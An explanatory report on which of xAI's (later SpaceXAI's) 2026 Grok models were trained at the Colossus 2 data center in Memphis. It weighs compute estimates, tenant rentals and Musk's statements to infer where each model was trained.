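# Grok models trained on xAI's Colossus 2 cluster during 2026

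## What are Grok and Colossus 2, and how is a model trained on such a cluster?

Grok is a family of large language models, which generate text and computer code one small piece at a time. It is made by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded in 2023, and powers the chatbot on the social network X, a separate app and a set of programming tools. Colossus 2 is a data center in the Memphis area that xAI built to train and run these models. xAI trained the earlier generations, Grok 3 and Grok 4, at Colossus 1, an older site in the same area. In the second half of 2026, the company released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. It is hard to establish how much of their training took place at Colossus 2, partly because a model goes through several stages of training, which can happen in different buildings.

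### The company and its names

xAI has changed owner once and name twice in 2026. It had itself bought X in March 2025, in an all-stock deal that SiliconANGLE (2025) put at $33 billion. On February 2, 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the price tag in the title, which covers the two companies together. Musk wanted the merger partly in order to build data centers in space, according to Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and in July xAI became SpaceXAI.

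The name SpaceXAI lasted about three months. On October 4 Musk posted that he would change it to SpaceXSI, following President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) and Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) reported this the same day. The change went through, and SpaceXSI is the name used throughout Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026), published on December 1. The announcements of Grok 4.5 and 4.6 predate the change, so SpaceXAI is still the name to look for in records of this year's models.

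SpaceX also bought Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. According to Cursor, the process began in April 2026, when the two companies announced a partnership on model training. SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June and completed it on August 14, through a share exchange with an implied value of $60 billion. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) describes the purchase as an attempt by SpaceX, which had won few business customers for its own AI, to gain ground on its two leading rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. On November 30 the Cursor product was renamed Grok Build, previously the name of SpaceXAI's own coding tool.

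When Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, Cursor was a partner that had signed a merger agreement but was not yet a subsidiary. It had already supplied data and helped train the model.

### The site

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group's database of data centers, lists Anthropic and Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. Epoch AI uses satellite and drone images, company disclosures and estimates of the cooling equipment to infer that the site runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. These chips are called GB200 and GB300 when Nvidia packages them with its own central processor. Much of the electricity comes from gas turbines that xAI installed just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put them there because approval was quicker.

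In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running and called it the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX made a similar claim in its S-1, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI* reports that the company lists a gigawatt-scale AI training cluster there among its industry firsts. But *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), a press account of the same filing, reports that SpaceX gives about one gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 alone had 239 megawatts of IT power in mid-January, meaning the power that the computing equipment itself draws. If that estimate is roughly right, Musk was describing the site as planned.

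In the filing, SpaceX describes both sites as serving Grok's training and its inference, which means running the finished model for users. It does not specify which models it trained or ran at each site.

### From base model to numbered release

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Text goes in as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and the calculation gives a probability for every possible next token. At the start of training, the parameters are random. The cluster runs a batch of text through the model and compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. It then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process with the next batch.

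No single chip can hold a large model or process its training data in a reasonable time, so engineers split both across thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange results in every cycle, and a slow link delays all of them. This is the main reason to put so many chips in one place.

A Grok model goes through up to four stages:

- **Pretraining** is the process just described, on a very large amount of general data. Musk calls it initial training. It is usually the longest stage, and its product is the base model, which can continue almost any text but is unreliable at following instructions.
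- **Supplemental training** is SpaceXAI's name for further training of a base model on selected data. It comes before the model learns to behave as an assistant.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses example requests with good answers, and shifts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers of that kind.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** uses tasks and scores. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic test or another model grades them, and training raises the probability of whatever the better attempts had in common. For a programming task the grade may simply be whether the finished program passes its tests.

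SFT and RL together are called post-training. RL uses a cluster differently from pretraining because much of the work is generating attempts, which separate groups of chips can do without constant communication. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) describes attempts that run for many hours while learning continues on the rest of the system.

Engineers can save a copy of the model after any stage and resume training from it later, so one base model can yield several releases, and a higher version number doesn't necessarily mean a new base model. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 by training the previous model further and then applying SFT and RL. This helps explain how Grok 4.6 could come out only five weeks after Grok 4.5.

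The stages also don't have to run at the same site. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.5 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in two minutes. A company can therefore pretrain a model in one data center and run the RL in another without much trouble. "Trained on Colossus 2" may be true of a model's RL but not its pretraining, or the reverse, so the claim means little unless the stage is specified.

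### Parameters, experts and FLOP

The size of a model in parameters determines how much memory it needs. The same 1.5 terabytes would fill 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, before any room for the data passing through. (Training takes several times more memory than this, because the cluster also has to store the intended changes.)

SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. In this design, large parts of the calculation exist in many parallel versions, called experts. A small routing component sends each token through only a few of them, so the model's size does not directly determine the amount of computation. The total parameters are all those in the model's file, and the active parameters are those used to process one token.

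Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters that every token uses and 90 experts of 10 billion parameters each, for a total of 1 trillion. If the router sends each token to four experts, the active count is 100 + 40 = 140 billion, and processing a token takes about a seventh of the compute it would take in a model of the same size without experts. Two models with 1 trillion parameters can therefore differ several-fold in the compute they need for training and use, so working out the training compute requires the active count as well as the total.

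The unit for that is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Passing a token through the model takes about two FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the changes takes about four more. This gives a standard approximation for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training the invented model, which has 140 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula does not apply directly to RL, where much of the cluster's compute goes to generating attempts, some of which contribute nothing to learning.

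Clusters contain different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Epoch AI counts the first 110,000 GB200 processors at Colossus 2 as 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per processor. Its figures for the site also imply that one H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up computation.

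How long the invented training run takes depends partly on utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If utilization is 40%, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations per second and finish the 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in about 29 hours. With 16-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at half the speed, the same run takes about 58 hours. Frontier runs are much larger than this example, but the number format can change estimates of their duration too, and companies seldom publish it.

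### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI trained Grok 2 on around 15,000 H100s, as Fortune (2024) reported, and built its first Memphis cluster, Colossus 1, to train the next generation. The site opened in September 2024 with 100,000 chips. Musk hoped to release Grok 3 by that December and thought it should then be the most powerful AI in the world; xAI released it in February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok 3 is now available, beats ChatGPT in some benchmarks* (2025) reports that xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s, using ten times the computation of Grok 2.

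Grok 4 followed in July 2025. By then Colossus 1 had grown to more than 200,000 chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated its power at about 300 megawatts. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says that the company scaled up pretraining for Grok 3, then used the whole cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale" for Grok 4, with more than ten times as much computation as before and a sixfold gain in efficiency from new infrastructure and algorithms. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, the equivalent of running all 200,000 chips for 51 days.

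xAI did not write in that announcement that Grok 4 used the Grok 3 base, but the evidence points that way. A slide in the launch broadcast showed the same amount of pretraining for both models, and xAI charged software developers the same price for both, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Equal prices suggest a similar cost per token, and so a similar number of active parameters. None of this excludes a second base model of the same size, though it is hard to see why xAI would have paid for one.

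Because the two models share a base, it matters whether "ten times" refers to RL or to all of training. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of computation for each model, and RL took 10 units for Grok 3 and 100 for Grok 4. RL would then have grown tenfold, while the total would have grown only from 110 to 200. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the factor of ten to the training of the whole model, which is hard to reconcile with equal pretraining and an RL run about as large as the pretraining. The article also gives Grok 4's size as 1.7 trillion parameters without citing a source, while listing the details of its architecture as undisclosed.

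xAI did not use Colossus 2 for either model. According to Epoch AI, the cluster's first chips began operating around October 2025, three months after Grok 4 was released.

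## How much computing power did Colossus 2 have, and how much of it was free for Grok?

In January 2026, Colossus 2 was probably running at about a quarter of the gigawatt that Musk announced. It had quadrupled in size by mid-June, but by then SpaceX had begun renting part of it to Anthropic. In late September, Grok and Cursor probably still had the equivalent of 750,000 to 1.1 million H100 chips at the site, roughly three to four times the capacity of all of Colossus 1. SpaceX has not published how it divides the site, so that range is inferred by subtracting the known and likely rentals from the estimated total.

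### The gigawatt claim

In his January announcement, Musk forecast that power consumption at Colossus 2 would rise to 1.5 gigawatts by April, more than the peak load of San Francisco, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world*. Tom's Hardware linked the gigawatt figure to 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300.

Epoch AI disputed the claim on January 19. In a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, it wrote that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 such chips at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware put the cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI now expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May, rather than in February as it had forecast when it launched its data center database.

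Epoch AI has since published this timeline. The chip counts are inferred by matching Epoch AI's estimates to SpaceX's filing. The last column is also inferred, by multiplying IT power by 1.3, which Epoch AI gives as the typical ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power.

| Date | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Total facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2026 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | about 310 MW |
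| April 6, 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | about 640 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | about 1,230 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | – | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | about 1,990 MW |

Part of the disagreement could be about which equipment is counted toward a gigawatt. The narrowest measure covers only the servers that hold the AI chips. IT power also includes the other computing equipment, and facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. But even facility power was only about 310 megawatts at Colossus 2 in January. Adding Colossus 1, whose IT power Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates at 340 megawatts, brings the two sites to roughly 750 megawatts.

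The one-gigawatt figure is about right if it describes what xAI had planned or ordered. SpaceX's filing implies about 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, so 550,000 of them would draw about 1.1 gigawatts. The power supply on order was similar in size. SemiAnalysis had earlier counted 1,140 megawatts of gas turbines that the supplier Solaris had assigned to xAI, including about 240 megawatts at Colossus 1. Only about 460 megawatts were in operation or under construction at the time.

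Musk's later figures support the reading that the gigawatt announced in January was a plan. On September 25 he posted that Colossus 2 had 550,000 chips, the same number Tom's Hardware had associated with the January announcement. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the site passed a gigawatt of total facility power between early April and mid-June. Facility power in April was probably below 700 megawatts, far short of Musk's target of 1.5 gigawatts by that month.

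### Where the estimates come from

The chip counts come from SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 1 version of its prospectus, describes three steps at Colossus 2:

- a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 megawatts of "compute power", which xAI brought online in 91 days
- a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 megawatts, which took 64 days
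- a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300 processors and over 400 more megawatts, which SpaceX still described as an expectation

The filing gives no dates for these steps, but Epoch AI estimates them from satellite and aerial images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment limits how many chips can run. Epoch AI identifies and measures the chillers and fans in the images and estimates how much heat they can remove. In September 2025 it counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. By October 19 the gas turbines also looked connected, and Epoch AI concluded that this was the first cluster in SpaceX's filing. Earlier posts by Musk fit that date.

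In January a new array of large fans looked almost complete, but Epoch AI left its capacity estimate unchanged. It added the second cluster in April, when the array was working. If some of the new fans were already running in January, the true capacity that month would have been somewhat higher than 239 megawatts, though the cooling estimate of 350 megawatts still rules out anything near a gigawatt.

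Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX's "compute power" covers only the chip servers, so its own figures for IT power are about 14% higher. It converts SpaceX's 210, 430 and 830 megawatts to 239, 490 and 946 megawatts of IT power.

The June estimate is less certain than the earlier two. It includes chips from a phase that SpaceX had only said it expected to complete, and Epoch AI infers from the images that SpaceX had completed it. Epoch AI calculates that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the electricity supply about 900, compared with its published estimate of 946. A gap of 5 to 10% is small for this method, but it means the images are stronger evidence for the scale of the expansion than for every chip running.

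Epoch AI's projection of 1.5 gigawatts for 2027 assumes that a third building opens, followed by three more cooling arrays. Even then, the permanent cooling would support only about 1.39 gigawatts, so the projection also depends on mobile coolers.

In the filing, SpaceX reports a company-wide "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March. It calculates this by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power each one draws. The figure leaves out cooling and does not measure actual power use. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 account for 430 megawatts. Colossus 1 would add about 320, based on Musk's September count of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s and the filing's figures for power per chip. That leaves about 250 megawatts unexplained. SpaceX may have already installed over 100,000 chips of the next phase and counted them before they were in use.

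### The expansion in the autumn

Musk's September 25 post also gave a schedule for adding chips. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that the 550,000 chips in place were 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Another 220,000 GB300s would start running the following week and 220,000 more in November, and a third batch of the same size might follow by the end of December if all went well. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put the resulting total at nearly 1.44 million chips, including the 230,000 at Colossus 1.

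SpaceX's quarterly figures allow a partial check. At about 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 and everything at Colossus 1 come to about 1.4 gigawatts. SpaceX reported the same nameplate capacity for the end of June, according to Fortune (2026), so the 550,000 chips may have been installed by then. The company reported 1.7 gigawatts for September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). The extra 0.3 gigawatts correspond to about 150,000 GB300s, so most of the first new batch was probably in place within days of Musk's post, provided that SpaceX had not added many chips elsewhere. Nameplate capacity counts chips from the day they are installed, so these may not have been running yet.

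There is no comparable evidence yet for the other two batches. On October 20, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, forecast that capacity would approach 2 gigawatts by the end of that month and reach 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year. In August the company had told investors only that it expected to exceed 2 gigawatts. The first two batches would bring the total to about 2.3 gigawatts and all three to about 2.7, so Johnsen's year-end forecast will be met only if a good part of the December batch arrives on time or SpaceX adds capacity elsewhere. SpaceX has not yet reported its capacity for any date after September 30.

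At least some of the new capacity depends on new buildings. On November 3, ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported that Musk had announced two more sites for Colossus 2, Gun Range and Spam, in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX planned to have them by the end of the year. By then, Musk was using the name Colossus 2 for more than the three buildings covered by Epoch AI's projection. This may be why his year-end total of 1.21 million chips, or about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, is so far above the 1.8 million that Epoch AI projected in August for early 2027.

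### Who else used the site

Anthropic is the largest known tenant. Willison (2026) quotes a passage of the prospectus describing agreements from May 2026 that give Anthropic capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was ramping up. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could in principle take the chips back for Grok after that period. According to the same passage, Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2.

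The passage does not say how many chips are at each site. Fortune (2026) reports roughly 325,000 for the two together. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of all of Colossus 1 and dates its use of Colossus 2 from June. From these facts, robonomics, in *SpaceX*, an analysis of the prospectus, subtracts 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 from the total and infers that Anthropic rents about 95,000 GB200 or GB300 chips at Colossus 2. Another reported figure for Colossus 1, 220,000, would give 105,000. If the chips rented at Colossus 2 are all GB200s, Anthropic has taken over nearly all of the site's first cluster.

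Reflection, another AI developer, agreed to rent GB300 chips at Colossus 2 from July for $150 million a month, according to Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*. Under other contracts, Anthropic pays an average of about $3,800 per chip per month across old and new types, and Google pays about $8,400. At those prices, Reflection's fee would cover between 18,000 and 39,000 chips. The lower end is more likely because the Anthropic average includes many older, cheaper chips.

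Google's contract is the largest unknown. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that it covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month from October 2026, after a ramp-up at a reduced fee through September. The news site tbreak noted that SpaceX did not disclose which data center Google would use. Colossus 2 is the obvious candidate, since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1. But Google's chips could have come from the batch due in October, which would have left the 550,000 already there unaffected.

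Cursor also used the site under its training partnership with SpaceX. The number of chips Cursor had is not public, and its share is hard to separate from Grok's, so the calculation below counts Cursor's use as part of the computing power available to SpaceX itself.

### What was left

Subtracting the tenants gives the following estimates. They convert chips at Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

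| Date | Chips at the site | Rented out | Left for Grok and Cursor | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 110,000 | none known | 110,000 | 278,000 |
| April | 220,000 | none known | 220,000 | 556,000 |
| Mid-June | 440,000 | 0–105,000 | 335,000–440,000 | 850,000–1,110,000 |
| Late September | 550,000 | 113,000–254,000 | 296,000–437,000 | 750,000–1,100,000 |

The June range is wide because Anthropic's capacity was still ramping up. The low end of the September range applies if Google already had all its chips and they came out of the 550,000, and the high end applies if Google had none. Neither end includes the batch due the following week.

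Even the low end, 750,000 H100-equivalents, could have repeated Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours of training in about two weeks at the same utilization.

These figures are an upper limit on what SpaceXAI could use for training, because it also needs computing power to serve Grok's users. SpaceX's prospectus reports about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, and says its image and video generator produced about 10 billion images and over 2 billion videos a month. Since Anthropic took over Colossus 1, that work has had to run at Colossus 2 or on computers that SpaceX rents from others. SpaceX does rent some, since it lists higher cloud computing costs among the reasons for its AI business's losses. It does not say how much of Colossus 2 goes to training and how much to serving users. If serving took half of the remainder, the September range for training would fall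 to between 375,000 and 550,000 H100-equivalents.

The site may also have unreported tenants. SpaceX earned $7.0 billion from AI solutions and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic and Reflection account for about $4.2 billion of that at their contract prices. Google's reduced fee, Cursor's sales and Grok subscriptions could make up the rest, but without a breakdown, some of it could also have come from another customer at the site.

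## Which Grok models were trained on Colossus 2?

Grok 5 is the only numbered model that SpaceX has named in a regulatory filing as in training at Colossus 2, and the company has not released it. Of the released models, Grok 4.5 was very probably trained there, and SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 on top of it. Grok 4.7 was probably trained there too, but the main evidence is that the company had few other places to train it. There is no direct evidence on whether Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, two smaller models from early 2026, were trained there.

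All the parameter counts in this table come from Musk. SpaceXAI gave none when it announced Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

| Model | Release date (2026) | Stated parameters | Evidence for Colossus 2 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | February 17 (beta) | 0.5T | None. Its base model is linked to an older type of chip that the site lacks | Unknown |
| Grok 4.3 | April 17 (beta) | 0.5T | None | Unknown |
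| Grok 4.4 | Probably never released | 1T | Musk listed two 1T models in training there | Stated by Musk for the 1T models, without the name |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | 1.5T | Trained on GB300 chips; Musk listed two 1.5T models there | Inferred from the chips named, with support from Musk |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 1.5T | Built on Grok 4.5 | Inferred from Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 2.1T | The company had rented out its other large site | Inferred by elimination |
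| Grok 4.8 | In testing | 2.5T | As for Grok 4.7 | Inferred by elimination |
| Grok 5 | Unreleased | 6T or 10T | Named in SpaceX's prospectus | Stated in a filing |
| Imagine V2 | No confirmed date | None | Musk listed it | Stated by Musk |

### The seven models of April 8

The most specific statement about what ran on Colossus 2 is an April 8 post by Musk. Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2*, a page that collects popular posts on the subject, reproduces it. Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had seven models in training, with "some catching up to do": Imagine V2, two variants of a 1T model, two variants of a 1.5T model, a 6T model and a 10T model.

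A few days earlier, Musk had said that Grok 4.20 had half as many parameters as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a tenth as many as Claude Opus, according to *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026), a blog post written partly with AI. That put Sonnet at about 1 trillion parameters and Opus at about 5 trillion. These are Musk's figures for a competitor's models, so they are better evidence of what he was aiming for than of how large the Claude models are.

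Musk's April post gave the models' sizes but not their version numbers, so the only way to match his list to later releases is by size. He also did not say what stage of training each model had reached, and "in training" could describe both a model in its first week of pretraining and one close to release.

The site could plausibly have trained all seven models on the list. Epoch AI estimates that it had 220,000 chips that week, or about 31,000 per model if the seven shared them equally. SpaceXAI later said that it used "tens of thousands" of chips for Grok 4.5. Musk had also been expanding the programme for some weeks. On March 17 he announced that three models for Grok Build would be in training by the end of that week, according to Basenor's *xAI to Run Three Grok Models in Training at Once This Week* (2026). Some of those three may have been among the seven.

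Imagine V2 is the planned successor to Grok's image and video generator, separate from the numbered series of language models. The only evidence for its training at Colossus 2 is Musk's post.

### The 1T models and Grok 4.4

In a roadmap from the same spring, Musk planned to follow the 0.5T Grok 4.3 with a 1T Grok 4.4 in early May and a 1.5T Grok 4.5 three weeks later, according to ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models*. Grok 4.5 came out in July instead.

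One article, Noqta's (2026) on the private testing of Grok 4.5, says that Grok 4.4 was also released, in late May. This is probably a mistake. The newsletter roo reports Musk's statement that Grok 4.5, at 1.5T, is three times the size of its predecessor. The predecessor must then have had 0.5T, the size of Grok 4.3. If a 1T model had come out in between, Grok 4.5 would have been only one and a half times the size of its predecessor. *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026), which the software company MindStudio first published on May 1, also listed Grok 4.4 at 1T. When MindStudio updated the page in August, it noted at the top that Grok 4.5 had shipped, but the note did not mention a release of Grok 4.4. Noqta may have mistaken the planned date for the actual one.

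Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have explained what became of the two 1T models. The simplest explanation is that the 1.5T models were already in training in April and made a 1T release pointless once they were ready. Or xAI may never have intended to release both. Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026) suggests that xAI trained two variants of the same size to compare designs, in which case it would have expected to drop one of each pair. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and runs a news page, and this was its own interpretation of the post.

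### Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI said in its Grok 4.5 announcement that it had trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300s, but it did not name the site. The chip model is the most useful detail in any of the three release announcements, because the company's two sites had different chips.

The GB300 clusters that SpaceX describes in its prospectus are at Colossus 2, and the first was probably running by early April, three months before Grok 4.5 was released. Neither Epoch AI nor Saleem lists any GB300s at Colossus 1. So if xAI trained Grok 4.5 on its own GB300s, it did so at Colossus 2.

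xAI probably didn't use another company's GB300s, because it would have needed tens of thousands of them at a time when SpaceX had enough capacity to rent out its own chips, soon including GB300s. It's still possible, since SpaceX pays for some outside cloud computing and a cloud company could have supplied them.

According to US government court documents cited in Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Colossus 2 and a third site, a campus called Colossus 3, run classified work for the military. Colossus 3 may be the building in Southaven, Mississippi that tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* described as still under conversion some weeks after Grok 4.5 came out. If so, it was finished too late to be used for Grok 4.5.

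The April list also supports this conclusion. Musk calls the base model of Grok 4.5 "V9". According to a paraphrase of his post by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, V9 has about 1.5T parameters and xAI optimized it for Blackwell chips such as the GB300. Musk wrote the post when V9 had just finished training and xAI had not yet added the data from Cursor. Given its size and its completion in the months before July, V9 is very likely one of the two 1.5T models that Musk listed at Colossus 2 in April.

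The two arguments also cover different stages of training. The April list concerns base models, so it mainly supports the claim that pretraining took place at the site. SpaceXAI's statement about GB300s covers training in general, and the company describes RL running across tens of thousands of chips in the same announcement. The evidence is weaker for the stage in between, when xAI added Cursor's data. Epoch AI lists Cursor as a user of Colossus 2, but lists only Anthropic at Colossus 1.

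Other evidence is consistent with this but adds little. On June 1, five weeks before the release, SpaceX wrote in the prospectus that Colossus 2 was powering training for its "next frontier models, including Grok-5". These models could include Grok 4.5, but SpaceX did not name it. TheNote's *Scoop*, a summary of an Axios article, reports that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on capacity that it also leases to Anthropic and Google. This does not establish which of the two sites it used, because Anthropic rents chips at both.

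xAI could still have done a smaller part of the training on other hardware, for example by beginning pretraining on the first cluster's GB200s or generating some of the RL attempts elsewhere. But if most of the training happened away from Colossus 2, xAI must have rented a very large GB300 cluster without mentioning it, and Musk's list must refer to two other models of the same size.

### Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 and the 2T model

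For a few weeks in July, it was unclear which version number the next, larger base model would have. Musk had first said that a model of about 2T parameters would be Grok 4.6. Basenor's *Grok 4.5, 4.6, and Tavily* (2026) reports that he changed the plan on July 28. Grok 4.6 would now be a 1.5T model with better SFT and RL, due around August 7. Grok 4.7, a 2.1T model, would follow a few weeks later and would be slightly slower but better in every other respect.

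Some coverage mixed up the two plans. tbreak gave the new sizes correctly but still described Grok 4.6 as having a bigger base model than Grok 4.5, though both have 1.5T parameters by Musk's figures.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says that the model builds on Grok 4.5, while its *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says that Grok 4.7 uses "a new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6. The model that Musk first called Grok 4.6 is therefore almost certainly the one released as Grok 4.7, and 2T was probably 2.1T rounded down.

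SpaceXAI has not confirmed Musk's figure of 2.1T parameters for Grok 4.7, which is 40% more than Grok 4.6. It serves both models at the same price and speed. The unchanged price neither supports nor contradicts Musk's figure, because if Grok 4.7 is also a mixture-of-experts model, its active parameters may have grown much less than its total parameters.

SpaceXAI named neither the chips nor the location for Grok 4.6. If the model shares the V9 base with Grok 4.5, as "builds on" suggests, it was pretrained wherever V9 was, very probably at Colossus 2. SpaceXAI could conceivably have started again from the second 1.5T variant, but the answer would be the same because Musk listed both variants at the same site.

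It is harder to tell where SpaceXAI ran the supplemental training, SFT and RL that were new in Grok 4.6. These stages presumably took place mostly in July and early August. Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1 by then, so Colossus 2 was the only large site known to be available to SpaceXAI. Rented cloud chips are a more realistic alternative here than for Grok 4.5, because these stages usually need fewer chips than pretraining and SpaceXAI has not said which type of chip it used.

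Even the pretraining location of Grok 4.7 has to be inferred from timing and available capacity. The April list has no 2.1T model, so xAI probably began training it after April 8. That fits Noqta's report that Musk promised to train and release new models from scratch every month until the end of 2026. A run that began in late spring or summer could have used Colossus 1 only briefly, if at all, before Anthropic took over. xAI probably still had the equivalent of at least 850,000 H100s at Colossus 2 in mid-June.

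This argument is reasonable but weaker than the one for Grok 4.5, because it depends on there being no other large cluster, and neither Musk nor SpaceXAI is known to have named the site or the chips. Grok 4.7 was probably trained at Colossus 2. If so, it would be the first released Grok model developed entirely after the site reached several hundred megawatts.

On September 14, Musk said that Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters and that the company was training it with new software written in C++, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿*, 2026). The April list doesn't include a model of this size either.

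The software provides one more hint. In late May, Basenor's *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs* (2026) described a new training system, presumably the same one, as being built for Colossus 2. The chip count in the title doesn't identify the site, because it matches the first two clusters at Colossus 2 combined, the next batch of GB300s there, and the usual count for Colossus 1. The stronger evidence for Colossus 2 is that SpaceX had already promised Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so it had little reason to write new training software for that site.

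### Grok 5

The evidence for Grok 5 comes from SpaceX's prospectus. In the original filing, which Willison quoted on May 20, SpaceX described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", and it kept the sentence in the amended version of June 1. This is stronger evidence than a post on X because a company selling shares to the public in the United States can be liable to investors for false statements in its registration documents.

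However, the amended filing is not entirely consistent about whether training had begun. SpaceX uses the present tense in the summary and the discussion of its finances, but in the section on its growth strategy it writes that Colossus 2 "will also provide the compute to train" the model. A plausible explanation is that SpaceX drafted this passage earlier and did not update it. The passage could also refer to later training, since a model in pretraining has several stages ahead of it. The two direct statements that training was under way outweigh this sentence, which does not contradict them.

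SpaceX's filing confirms Grok 5's name and training site but does not give its size. SpaceX wrote only that the training of its next generation of models "is expected to scale toward multiple trillions of parameters". This is more cautious than Musk's post eight weeks earlier, in which he wrote that a 6T and a 10T model were already in training. Lawyers may have preferred vague language, or the two largest runs may have been at an early stage.

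It is also unclear which of the two large models is Grok 5. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article from early December, Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6T parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. (This implies 3T for the older models, rather than the 1.7T that DeepLearning.AI gave for Grok 4.) The article adds that he listed both a 6T and a 10T model in April and has not specified which of them will be Grok 5.

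Several other accounts, including those by MindStudio and alby13, treat the 10T model as Grok 5. Noqta refers to Grok 5 "variants" that could reach 10T, which would allow for both. Whether the 10T model is Grok 5 affects estimates of training compute but not of the training site, because Musk placed both models at Colossus 2.

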